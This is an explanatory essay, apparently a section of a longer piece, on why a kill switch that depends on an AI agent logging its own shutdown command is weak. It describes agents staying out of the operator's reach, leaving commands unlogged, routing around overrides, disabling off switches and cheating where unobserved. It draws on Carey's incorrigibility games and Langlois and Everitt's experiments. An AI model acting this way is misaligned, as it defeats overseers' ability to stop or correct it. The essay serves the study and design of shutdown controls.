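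The bigger difficulty is that people want agents for long jobs. Suppose running the coffee machine is worth 1 an hour to the agent and r is 0.95. If the agent looks one hour ahead, logging is worth 0.05 and silence is worth −0.2, so it logs. If it looks two hours ahead, the values are 0.1 and 0.6, so it stays silent. But an agent that looks only one hour ahead would run the machine poorly, because it would have no reason to order beans for tomorrow.

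Thornley proves a more general version of this trade-off. Suppose an agent discovers facts and is patient enough to prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today. If someone is going to shut it down before tomorrow's work, it will give up today's 50 facts to prevent the shutdown, as long as that lets it discover the 101. More patient agents will give up more. Thornley still thinks training impatient agents is promising, but it works only if preventing shutdown always requires giving up more than the agent is willing to. An agent with no patience at all would look to us as if it were "flailing wildly", because it would consider only its next action.

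*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) also finds it plausible that there will be demand for agents that care about the longer term, and expects training on tasks with many steps to produce them by default. It adds that short-sightedness may be easier to create or check for than other properties of an agent's goals. A designer might therefore be able to keep an agent short-sighted if it only did small, separate jobs, but this would be much harder if it had to complete a month-long project.

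### If the agent cannot help writing the entry

Hard-coding the write doesn't make the agent's incentive to stay silent harmless, because the agent makes choices before the command arrives. It may not be able to choose what happens once a command reaches the routine, but it can still affect whether one ever does.

For this reason, Carey and Everitt model shutdown with two decisions, one before the human's instruction and one after it. Hard-coding determines only the second. *Corrigibility* uses the same two-step structure, and *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers agents that avoid situations in which their shutdown button would work. In the log-and-monitor scheme, the agent might favour jobs that take it out of the operator's reach, or behave in ways that make the operator less likely to send a command.

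Using the earlier numbers, suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will send a command, and r is 0.95. If it stays within reach, its expected utility is 9.05, because it gets 10 when there is no command and 0.5 on average when there is one. If it stays out of reach, it gets 8 instead of 0.5 when someone sends a command, since the operator may still stop it some other way. Its expected utility is then 9.8, minus whatever utility it loses by staying out of reach. So it will give up as much as 0.75 in utility to stay out of reach, even though there is only a 10% chance of a command.

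So hard-coding does help. An agent that can choose after a command has arrived gains 7.5 from silence, before any deductions. If it has to act in advance, it gains only 0.75 on average, because a command arrives only one time in ten. If staying out of reach lowers its payoff by 1, the agent won't do it.

But the agent will try to avoid a command if it finds a way to do so that loses it less than 0.75, or if it thinks the chance of a command is higher than about 13%. An agent has most reason to expect a command when it knows it is doing something its operator would object to, which is also when the operator most needs the scheme to work. And because the agent acts before anyone has sent a command, its behaviour may look like ordinary work. For example, a delivery robot that takes a route with no radio signal may be avoiding commands, or it may just be taking the shortest route.

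## What a log can prove and what it cannot

In a log-and-monitor scheme, the monitor can detect a self-destruct command only through a log entry that the agent writes. Cryptographers have studied since the 1990s how far a reader can trust a log on a machine that somebody might take over. Their methods protect existing entries, but the kill switch depends on the agent writing a new one, which it may have a reason not to do.

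### Three entries and a chain

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to keep a log on an untrusted machine so that an attacker who captures the machine can't secretly alter or destroy the earlier entries. One example of such a machine is an electronic wallet that only occasionally contacts a bank's trusted computer. The method combines a chain of hashes with a key that keeps changing.

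A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same hash, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. Suppose the office coffee agent has written three entries:

1. 08:00 Started work.
2. 09:30 Ordered beans.
3. 10:15 Received self-destruct command.

Call the texts M₁, M₂ and M₃, and the hash function H. In the simplified notation of Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, the log stores a hash Y with each text:

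Y₁ = H(M₁)

Y₂ = H(M₂ ‖ Y₁)

Y₃ = H(M₃ ‖ Y₂)

The sign ‖ joins two strings end to end, so Y₃ depends on all three texts. If somebody changes "beans" to "milk" in the second entry, Y₂ no longer matches that entry, and correcting Y₂ makes Y₃ wrong.

But anyone can calculate a hash, so a forger could recompute Y₂ and Y₃. The changing key prevents this. Before the first entry, the logging machine and the trusted machine agree on a secret key, A₁. The logging machine uses it to compute a seal on Y₁ that nobody can forge without the key. It then hashes the key to get the next one, A₂ = H(A₁), and permanently deletes A₁. It seals the second entry with A₂ and the third with A₃.

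Suppose an attacker takes over the machine at 11:00 and finds the current key, A₄. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so the attacker can't recover A₂ and can't seal a false version of the second entry. The trusted machine still has A₁ and can compute every later key from it, so it will detect any change to that entry when it checks the seals. This protection of earlier entries is called forward integrity, and Ma and Tsudik credit the cryptographers Bellare and Yee with defining it first.

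Ma and Tsudik also found two weaknesses that matter for a monitor that must act quickly. A reader without the keys might ask the trusted machine to check only the newest seal. The attacker could then change M₂, recompute the chain and add a fourth entry with a valid seal, because A₄ is the right key for it. The seals on the second and third entries would be wrong, but nobody would know until the trusted machine checked them individually.

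The attacker could also delete the newest entries. If the third entry disappears, the first two still fit together, and the log looks as though nothing has happened since 09:30. Adding another entry would expose the deletion, because sealing it correctly would require the deleted key A₃. Until then, the trusted machine can detect the deletion only if it has an expected entry count. Ma and Tsudik propose merging the seals into one that covers the whole log and erasing the separate ones, so that nobody can remove the last entry and produce a valid seal for the rest.

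This weakness is serious for a kill switch, because the self-destruct entry is the newest one when the monitor needs to read it. A crash can also lose the entry, even without an attacker. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a system that decides whether AI agents may use particular tools and records each decision in a hash chain. In one version, the database confirmed entries before they were safely on disk. Shaw crashed that version in five runs and lost the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, yet every chain still passed its check.

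### The entry nobody has written yet

Forward integrity protects only the log entries the machine wrote before the takeover. Schneier and Kelsey say in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that no security measure can protect later entries, because the machine will then write whatever the attacker wants. They say the primary limitation of their method is that an attacker can leave the old entries alone and keep adding new ones. The attacker might even log a fake break-in hours after the real one.

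In the log-and-monitor scheme, the agent produces the log itself, so this can happen without an outside attacker. Forward integrity would help stop the agent from secretly deleting such an entry later, but it can't make the agent write one.

Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, make the stricter assumption that the logging machine may be dishonest from the beginning. It has to issue a signed summary of the whole log each time it adds an event. Outside auditors who hold earlier summaries can then demand proof that the log still contains everything those summaries covered. The design arranges the hashes in a tree, so proving that an event is in a log of 80 million takes 3 KB of data, while a hash chain might need 800 MB.

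Even so, the guarantee applies only after a client has correctly submitted an event, and Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client could submit garbage. In the kill switch, the agent is the client. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, excludes completeness from its goals and guarantees only the integrity of events that reach the recorder.

The record of an AI agent's work is usually written by its harness, the software that runs an AI model as an agent. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hash chain would expose a false record. The researchers added a hash chain to the harness of the coding tool aider and made the harness write false records. The chain verified in all 28 runs, including 14 in which the harness left out a reply from the model and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

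They also found unplanned gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool request per reply. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies from one company's model, for this or one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs.

Careful reading doesn't reliably expose an omission either. Dai and colleagues asked an AI examiner whether records from aider were faithful. It called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. It caught all 14 invented sentences. The samples are small and the researchers caused the falsehoods, so the results don't show how often an agent would hide something. They do suggest that omissions are harder to spot than inventions, and an omission is enough to defeat the kill switch.

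### Why silence is ambiguous

Suppose the monitor reads the coffee agent's log at 10:20 and finds only the first two entries, both with valid seals. The log would be identical whether nobody had sent a command or the operator had sent one at 10:15 and the agent hadn't recorded it.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this point for rules that check a claim about an agent against records and return "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". A rule is sound if its "supported" and "contradicted" results are never wrong. If the same records fit one history in which the claim is true and another in which it is false, a sound rule must return "undecidable", because it gives the same result for both histories and either definite result would be wrong in one of them. Signatures and hash chains don't change this, because leaving out an event alters neither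 the remaining entries nor their signatures.

An auditor who reaches "undecidable" can ask for another record, but the monitor has to either trigger the cut-off or let the agent run. If the log shows no command, the monitor assumes that nobody has sent one, which is wrong whenever a command goes unrecorded. That can also happen by accident, such as through a lost message, a crash in the logging routine or a full disk.

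The presence of a log entry can be much better evidence than its absence. The operator could digitally sign each command, the agent could copy the signed command into the log, and the monitor could check the signature. The agent then couldn't invent a command, but it could still leave one out.

### The redundancy dilemma

An operator with a trusted channel to the monitor can fix this by reporting each command as it is sent to the agent, which makes the agent's entry unnecessary. Without such a channel, the monitor has to rely on the agent, and an entry written by the agent is no more trustworthy than the agent itself.

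Schneier and Kelsey recognised a similar limit on secure logs. If the logging machine had a reliable, fast and permanent connection to the trusted machine, it could send each entry there immediately, and their method would be unnecessary. They treat how often to send entries as a trade-off. A designer should send them at least once or twice a minute if they expect a takeover every minute, but can send them less often if they expect takeovers to be rare.

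This means that secure logs are often useful, but the log-and-monitor scheme rarely is. A busy log can produce a lot of data, whereas a shutdown command is short and the operator may only ever send one. Schneier and Kelsey describe a version in which somebody sets up a log by reading about 22 digits over the telephone. A connection that poor could still carry a shutdown command. It must be rare for an operator to have a connection to the monitor that is good enough to trust but too poor to carry the command.

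Someone with access only to the agent can reach the monitor only through the log entry. This will work if the agent is indifferent to shutdown or unable to interfere, but a built-in self-destruct function would probably work on most such agents too.

A designer could instead put a gateway in front of the agent to record every command before passing it on. This closes the gap if every command goes through the gateway and the agent can't alter what the gateway writes. But the gateway is then a trusted channel to the monitor, so the agent's own entry is redundant again. Sending the command by both routes protects against accidents, because a message lost on one route may arrive by the other, but it adds little protection against an agent that resists shutdown.

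### What the agent's log is good for

An agent's log is more useful when somebody can compare it with an independent record. If the operator's list shows three self-destruct commands and the agent's log shows two, one command went unrecorded, but the comparison may not explain why. In Zhao's example, a signed log shows three emails from an agent's account, but the mail gateway delivered four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

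Dai and colleagues tested such a comparison. They kept a second record outside the harness, where the harness couldn't write to it or bypass it. This record covered the harness's messages to and from the model, and the processes and file changes on the computer. Comparing the two records in both directions shows what the harness left out and what it added. The comparison caught all 28 false records that the hash chain had passed. In a later test, with rules fixed beforehand, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

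A second record can also be wrong if it covers only what the agent was told. In 14 further runs, the researchers set up a harness to change failing test results to passing ones before they reached the model or the harness's own record. The independent record of messages also contained the false results, but the record of processes showed the failure in all 11 runs that had one to hide. A designer checking a kill switch should compare the log with the operator's copy of the command and with evidence that the agent's process ended. Shaw found 287 requests whose decisions were recorded although the client never received an answer, and warns auditors not to take "recorded" to mean "ran".

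After a failed shutdown, the log can help investigators work out what happened. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prototype that replays the hash chain and reports the first entry that doesn't match. An auditor can then filter the entries to reconstruct a timeline, such as everything involving one model between two dates. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, but Zhao points out that the law doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

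An investigation comes too late for an urgent shutdown. The operator could speed up the comparison by sending a copy of each command straight to the monitor, which would trigger the cut-off if no matching log entry appeared within ten seconds. But the monitor would then already have the command, so it would not need the log to learn of it.

### Making silence mean stop

A dead man's switch stops a machine unless somebody keeps confirming that it may run. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* lists dead-man's controls among the industrial devices that can halt a process from outside it. A forum post, *Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, suggests powering a cluster of AI chips through a switch with a mechanical timer. The switch cuts the power if no human operator resets the timer.

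Shaw's system applies a similar rule to individual actions. The system records each decision before returning it, and a client set to "fail closed" refuses the action if no decision arrives. Shaw disrupted the system with 13 kinds of fault over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, and every decision it returned was on record. The rule works because the agent can't act without a recorded decision. But an agent that has just received a self-destruct command can keep running without a record of that command, so the designer has to make it need something else to continue, such as fresh permission.

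Permission to keep running has to come from outside the agent. Ma and Tsudik note that writing log entries at a fixed rate would expose deletions from the end of a log, although it would waste resources on most systems. A monitor could require a line from the coffee agent every minute and stop the agent if a line were missing. But an agent trying to keep running would write that line every minute and still leave out the command.

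*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes an off-switch built into AI chips. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits, each controlling an operation that the chip can't do without. A circuit generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer, which signs a licence for that number. The circuit then checks the signature and increases its allowance. Each operation uses up one unit, and the circuit stops working when the allowance reaches zero. An old licence can't be reused because it was signed for an earlier number.

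Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, offline chip in an unknown place. The design is meant to stop unauthorised use of chips, but an operator faces much the same difficulty with an agent that can keep commands out of a log. If the agent needs fresh permission to keep running, blocking messages or staying out of reach doesn't help it, because the operator can stop it by declining to renew, without a log entry or a working connection. The agent will still run until its current permission expires. If each permission lasts a day and the operator may decide to stop the agent at any time, this takes 12 hours on average.

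Shorter permissions reduce the delay but cause more false stops. Suppose permission lasts an hour and one renewal in 1,000 fails for an innocent reason, such as a network fault. With 8,760 renewals a year, the agent will stop by mistake about nine times. That may be tolerable for a coffee machine but not for an agent operating heavy machinery. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore the connection or deliver new licences by satellite or on a storage device.

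The switch also depends on whoever issues permission. A thief with the signing keys could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups of the keys in several places and requiring several parties to cooperate to use them. These precautions don't help if the issuer renews out of habit, or leaves the job to a program that renews the licence no matter what the agent does. The agent also has a reason to influence the issuer. A commenter on the forum post warns that someone who controls the switch could blackmail an AI that wants to survive.

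Another commenter points out that a physical switch works only on equipment that has one, so a copy of the AI running elsewhere wouldn't need permission. The post's author replies that cutting off 60% of a model's processors would still weaken it immediately. However, that wouldn't affect a complete copy on other machines. The hardware or software also has to stop the agent when its permission runs out. Petrie builds the check into circuits the chip needs to compute, so a chip without an allowance can't work properly. A timer in ordinary software has to trigger a separate cut-off, and if that fails, the agent will keep running without permission.

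## What a separate monitor can enforce

Something outside the agent has to act on the signal to stop, whether that signal is a log entry or an expired permission. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied what makes such a mechanism trustworthy and which rules it can enforce.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. The hardest threat to deal with was a malicious user who had every right to log in and write programs, and who might use a program to seize control of the operating system. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building these systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of permitted uses. It has to meet three requirements:

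1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. The system always consults it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Tampering would make the checks worthless. If some programs can skip the checks, those programs become part of the security mechanism, so they have to be tamper-proof and small as well. And if the mechanism is too big to analyse, nobody can know that it works in every case. Attacking a system to test it is no substitute, because a team that fails to break in has only shown that the system's security is unknown. (In 1972, no team that Anderson's panel knew of had failed.)

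Anderson applied the requirements to a real machine, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware acted as a simple reference monitor by keeping each user's program inside its own area of memory. But a program that needed to read from or write to a device had to call the operating system, which mostly ran with the memory check switched off, so some memory accesses went unchecked. Treating the operating system itself as the reference monitor wouldn't meet the requirements either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

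The main strength of the monitor in the log-and-monitor scheme is its small size, because it only has to read new lines, recognise one kind of entry, check a signature and trigger the cut-off. A monitor that used an AI model to interpret the log would lose this advantage.

How to protect the monitor from tampering depends on the agent's job. An agent that runs a coffee machine doesn't need access to the monitor's computer, so the designer can deny it access. An agent that looks after all the office's computers may need permission to restart programs and change settings, and the monitor is one of those programs. In that case, the designer would have to put the monitor and the cut-off on equipment the agent doesn't manage.

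The scheme does worst on the requirement that the system always consults the monitor. A reference monitor checks every request a program makes for a file before the program can get the file. In the scheme, the coffee agent can order beans, send emails and start other programs without the monitor checking any of these actions. The monitor acts only if the right entry appears in the log.

By Anderson's reasoning, the security mechanism includes whatever determines whether the monitor is consulted, which here is the logging routine. The routine is small enough to analyse, but it is tamper-proof only if the rest of the agent can't edit it. If the rest of the agent can, the whole agent becomes part of the mechanism, and an advanced agent is much too complicated to analyse completely.

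Anderson also lists the assumptions behind a reference monitor, including working hardware and protected communication between users and the system. Protected communication is a large assumption for a kill switch, because an agent trying to avoid shutdown has a reason to interfere with the operator's messages.

### Rules with a definite moment of violation

Even a monitor that meets all three requirements can't enforce every rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considers mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a mechanism knows what the program has done so far. It doesn't know what the program will do later, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider shows that this limits it to rules with three features:

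1. The rule judges each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing the program does later can put it right.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call these rules safety properties. Each of them says that some particular bad thing never happens.

One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first and moves to the second when the program reads a file. From then on, it terminates the program if the program tries to send a message.

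The rule "Stop when this entry appears" has the same form. The monitor starts in a state called "no command logged", where it permits every step. When the entry appears, the monitor moves to "command logged", where it permits none. If the coffee agent logs a self-destruct command at 10:15 and tries to order milk at 10:16, the attempted order violates the rule, and the monitor can stop the agent at that point.

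An actual log monitor would be a little weaker than this because it reads entries after the agent has written them, rather than inspecting each step beforehand. If it checks the log every five seconds, the agent can keep acting for up to five seconds after writing an entry that should trigger the kill switch.

Schneider assumes that the monitor can stop the program from taking further steps, that the program can't alter the monitor's state or rules, and that the monitor receives correct and complete information about what the program does. A successor on another computer breaks the first assumption, since it can keep taking steps after the original has ended. The third is even harder to meet in the log-and-monitor scheme, because the agent writes the only record that the monitor reads.

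Suppose the designer adds a rule that every command must eventually lead to a log entry. This isn't a safety property, because a missing entry could still appear later, so there is no moment at which the agent has definitely broken the rule. Schneider gives a similar example from online shopping. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except delivering the goods, but it can't guarantee delivery, because the seller may do nothing.

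A deadline would make it clear when a rule had been broken, but the monitor still couldn't prevent the violation. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates events that a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock. One of the paper's example rules forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure, which a monitor can enforce by blocking them until enough time has passed. Another requires a delivery within three time units after every request. If the deadline arrives without a delivery, the monitor can't stop the clock, so it can only observe the violation.

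The rule "Log the command within ten seconds" is like the delivery rule. Discovering a violation late matters less for a kill switch, because the monitor can still stop the agent in the eleventh second. But the monitor can time the deadline only if it already has the command.

Researchers have also designed monitors that can add or suppress a program's actions as well as terminate it, and some of these can enforce rules that aren't safety properties. In principle, such a monitor could write a missing log entry for the agent if it had information about the command.

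### Why avoidance is hard to observe

A designer probably most wants to enforce the rule "never act to avoid the entry". But a monitor that tracks only the delivery robot's movements can't distinguish between the robot taking the route with no radio signal to save time and taking it to avoid commands.

If engineers extended the radio signal to cover the route, a robot that was saving time would still take it, while one that was avoiding commands might look for another. This difference depends on other possible runs, so the rule lacks the first of Schneider's three features. Schneider excludes rules about the flow of secret information for the same reason. Whether a secret has influenced a program's output depends partly on what the output would have been if the secret had been different.

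*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) describes a similar rule about a secret file. Untrusted programs can list the files in a directory, but administrators don't want them to learn that one file exists. A program obeys the rule if it behaves exactly as it would if the file weren't there. No execution monitor can enforce this, because it would have to compare the program's actual behaviour with its behaviour in a run without the file.

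However, the administrators can enforce the rule without making the comparison. They can rewrite the program before it runs so that every list it receives leaves out the secret file. The program then can't react to the file, and if it would have ignored the file anyway, its behavior doesn't change.

The equivalent for a kill switch is to keep the agent from learning that the log entry leads to shutdown, or to have it plan as if entries never stopped anything. This is harder than hiding a file, because a program learns about the file from one list, while an agent can learn about the monitor in many ways.

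The designer could instead choose a stricter rule that a monitor can check. For example, the delivery robot might be forbidden to leave radio coverage for any reason. Schneider points out that a monitor enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original one, though it may stop harmless runs. In this case, the robot would lose some of its shortest routes. In the extreme case, the monitor forbids everything, which is safe but makes the agent useless.

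A stricter rule also covers only the kinds of avoidance that the designer has thought of. The rule about sending messages has the same weakness, because it works only if the designer has identified every way a program can send one.

### The computability argument

A broader objection is that no control program could reliably contain a very capable AI. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues imagine a control program that lets an AI act only if the action will harm nobody. This program would need a procedure, Harm(R, D), that correctly determines, for any program R and any input D, whether running R on D will harm people. They prove that no such procedure can exist.

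The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. No procedure can solve this for every program. If one could, somebody could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

Now take any program T and input I, and build a new program with two steps:

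1. Run T on I, cut off from the outside world.
2. Do something that harms people.

The new program harms people if T finishes and harms nobody if T runs forever. So running Harm on the new program would show whether T finishes. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so Harm can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and conclude that containing it, in their strict sense, is impossible.

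The theorem is correct, but it concerns a procedure that must judge every possible program correctly before it runs. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use billions of programs without any such guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that the programs won't start a war. They doubt that such confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

One way around the theorem is to limit which programs are built. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can tell, for every possible AI model, whether it is aligned. They propose building AI systems only from operations already proved to be aligned, and designing each system so that it always finishes in a finite number of steps.

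In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that this works at best for one fixed system at a time. If the system can rewrite itself, no general procedure can determine from its current safety certificate whether it will still be safe after the next change. Using a second AI as supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor capable of checking a general AI would itself be a general AI that needs checking.

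A monitor that reads one log line avoids all this because it doesn't predict anything. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program must never write to the part of a disk that starts the computer. No procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever break this rule. But a monitor can let the program run and stop it when it is about to write there.

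*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) distinguishes harmful actions from harmful text. If there is a list of harmful actions, a monitor can prevent all of them by stopping a program whenever its next action is on the list, and it will never stop a harmless program. To do this, the monitor has to see every action and be able to stop it. If the harm lies in the content of a text, the monitor has to tell harmful text from harmless text before anyone receives it. No monitor can be right every time if no procedure can always make that distinction.

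The log monitor's task is easy because it only has to check for a signed self-destruct command. The operator judges whether the agent is dangerous before sending that command. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the monitor, but it does rule out an automatic operator that examines any agent and sends the command exactly when the agent would otherwise do harm.

Rice's theorem, a close relative of that theorem, also limits what the designer can establish about the agent. No general procedure can answer any non-trivial question about what programs do, such as whether an agent will ever disable its logging routine. Monitoring the agent is again easier than predicting its behavior, because the designer could treat the logging routine like the protected part of the disk and have a monitor block every attempt to write to it. That would prevent the agent from editing the routine, but not from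 staying where no command could reach it.

### When the agent can go around the override

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* uses a set of small games to show how much difference this makes. In each game, an agent works for a person whose preferences it doesn't fully know. It treats the person's orders as evidence about those preferences, which can give it a reason to obey a shutdown order. Carey asks what happens if the programmers have made a mistake.

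The agent chooses between a cautious action, which is always worth 1 to the person, and a risky one, which is worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half. Only the person knows which case applies. The agent's reward function is correct in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, it contains a sign error that makes the agent count the −50 outcome as +54.

The faulty agent therefore expects at least 2 from the risky action, and takes it whatever the person says. The action is disastrous half the time, or in 5% of all cases, which contributes 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the expected result. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases contribute at most 1.9. On average, the person would be better off without the agent.

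Carey then lets the person order the agent to shut down before it reaches the risky outcome. This doesn't help, because the faulty agent still expects to do better by carrying on. It ignores the order in the same 5% of cases, so the −2.5 is unchanged.

In the next game, the programmers hard-code the agent to obey a shutdown order at that point. The person can order the cautious action first and shutdown second. A working agent obeys the first order and produces 1. A faulty agent ignores it and heads for the risky outcome, but shuts down when it reaches the point where the override applies, producing 0. The expected result is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The override makes a losing game winnable on average, even though the reward function is still faulty.

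The improvement disappears if the agent can reach the risky outcome by a detour that avoids the point where the override works. The faulty agent takes the detour, and the contribution of −2.5 returns. It doesn't need to know that it is faulty to do this. As far as it can tell, any shutdown order would be a mistake, but it knows that people occasionally make mistakes, and the detour removes that small risk.

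The hard-coded override in Carey's game corresponds to a logging routine, monitor and cut-off that all work perfectly. The detour corresponds to the agent staying out of the operator's reach. The game shows that this can cancel the whole benefit of those three parts, even when they work perfectly.

Carey tries to close the gap by changing the agent's rewards. A large reward for shutting down removes the faulty agent's reason to take the detour, but it also gives working agents a reason to shut down. They all do, and the expected result is 0. A more careful version gives the agent exactly the reward it would have expected if it had carried on from the point where the override applies. This works if the detour slightly lowers the agent's reward. If the detour slightly raises it, perhaps because the agent can put the shutdown equipment to another use, the agent takes the detour and the losses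 return.

An agent can't reliably check itself either. In one proposal, the agent follows orders for a while and tests how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it obeys orders from then on. Carey describes an agent whose software treats a good action and a bad action as the same, and always performs the bad one. Whenever the person chooses the good action, the agent records a correct prediction, so it passes its own test. If the good action were shutting down, the agent could ignore shutdown orders forever.

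Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend only on one small verified module, much like Anderson's reference monitor. This requires an agent with three properties:

1. A small verified module that watches for shutdown commands can override the agent's actions.
2. The agent has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. The agent has some small incentive to keep the module.

Engineers can provide the override from outside the agent. The other two properties concern the agent's own incentives, which the log-and-monitor scheme doesn't change. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe a system with all three, but the paper doesn't provide one.

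### How learning agents respond to an override

Whether an agent has an incentive to get rid of an override can depend on how developers train it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied four reinforcement-learning algorithms in situations where something outside the agent may replace the action it has chosen. The algorithms differ in how they work out what an action is worth:

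- Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best available action next.
- Virtual Sarsa assumes that the agent will take whichever action it would choose next.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that really happens next, including any override.
- Evolution strategies try out variations of the agent's behaviour and move towards those that earn the most reward overall.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa eventually learn the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever overrode the agent. The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Evolution strategies look for the behaviour that earns the most reward given that overrides happen. Empirical Sarsa falls in between, because it accounts for future overrides but chooses its current action as if nobody would override it.

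They then trained agents with each algorithm in three small simulated worlds:

| Algorithm | Disables its off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | What it does under oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Tries to cheat in the real task and gets caught |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Tries to cheat in the real task and gets caught |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Cheats in a simulation that nobody checks |
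| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Behaves well in the simulation and cheats in the real task |

In the off-switch world, the agent has to cross a grid to reach a goal. A supervisor may stop it from moving unless it has disabled its off switch. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa headed away from the button that disables the switch, while agents trained with the other two algorithms headed towards it.

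In the oversight world, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real. In the simulation, it earns 0 for completing the task honestly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In the real task, it earns 2 for honesty and 3 for exploiting the flaw. If it chooses the real task, a supervisor first checks what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor ends the real task and the agent gets −3.

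Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents chose reality, tried to cheat and got a reward of −3. Empirical Sarsa agents learned to avoid this and cheated in the simulation instead. Evolution strategies produced agents that behaved honestly in the simulation and cheated in reality, which earned them the full reward of 3. Each algorithm's behaviour was the same in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that got caught are probably preferable, even though they earned the least, because their failures alert the supervisor to the flaw in the reward.

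In the whisky world, drinking a bottle of whisky earns the agent a small reward, but afterwards many of its moves are random, so it has more trouble reaching the goal. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents drank it because they planned as if all their later moves would go as intended, which is also why they left the off switch alone. In Carey's terms, these agents have no incentive either to remove a shutdown module or to keep it.

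These are tiny worlds with very simple agents, so the results don't predict how a modern AI system would react to an override. But they show that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce an agent that resists one.

The log-and-monitor scheme may lose this benefit because of the way it stops the agent. An override doesn't affect what a Q-learning agent learns when the training treats it as a replacement for the agent's chosen action, but it does when the training treats it as an ordinary consequence of that action. Langlois and Everitt note that the agent would then learn to avoid the whisky.

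A shutdown triggered by a log entry seems to be an ordinary consequence of the agent's own action. The agent chooses to write the entry, the write goes through unchanged, and soon afterwards all reward stops. A Q-learning agent that went through this repeatedly in training would learn that writing the entry leads to a loss of reward. If the monitor replaced the agent's actions directly, with no log entry in between, Q-learning would give the agent no reason to resist.

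## How reliable the whole chain is

The log-and-monitor scheme works only if the agent logs the stop command, the monitor acts on the entry and the cut-off stops the agent. Suppose each of these three links works 99% of the time and their failures are unrelated. The whole chain then works about 97% of the time (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99), so it fails about three times as often as any single link. The operator also has to notice the problem and get the command to the agent. If those two steps are 99% reliable too, the figure falls to about 95%.

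### Adding a second monitor

The usual remedy for an unreliable part is to add a spare. If either of two monitors can trigger the cut-off, and they fail independently, the probability that both miss an entry is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, compared with 1% for a single monitor. The reliability of the whole chain rises only from 97% to 98%, because a second monitor doesn't make the log or the cut-off more reliable.

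The 0.01% figure also depends on the monitors failing for unrelated reasons. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several safeguards at once. Two monitors on the same computer both stop if it loses power, and a software update that changes the format of log entries could keep both from recognising a command.

Suppose each of two monitors fails 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures have a cause that disables both. These shared failures happen 0.1% of the time. The remaining failures, 0.9% for each monitor, coincide by chance about 0.008% of the time (0.009 × 0.009). Both monitors are therefore down about 0.11% of the time, roughly eleven times the figure for independent monitors. A third monitor with the same shared weakness would only lower this to 0.10%, so the designer would do better to remove the shared cause, for example by giving one monitor its own power supply.

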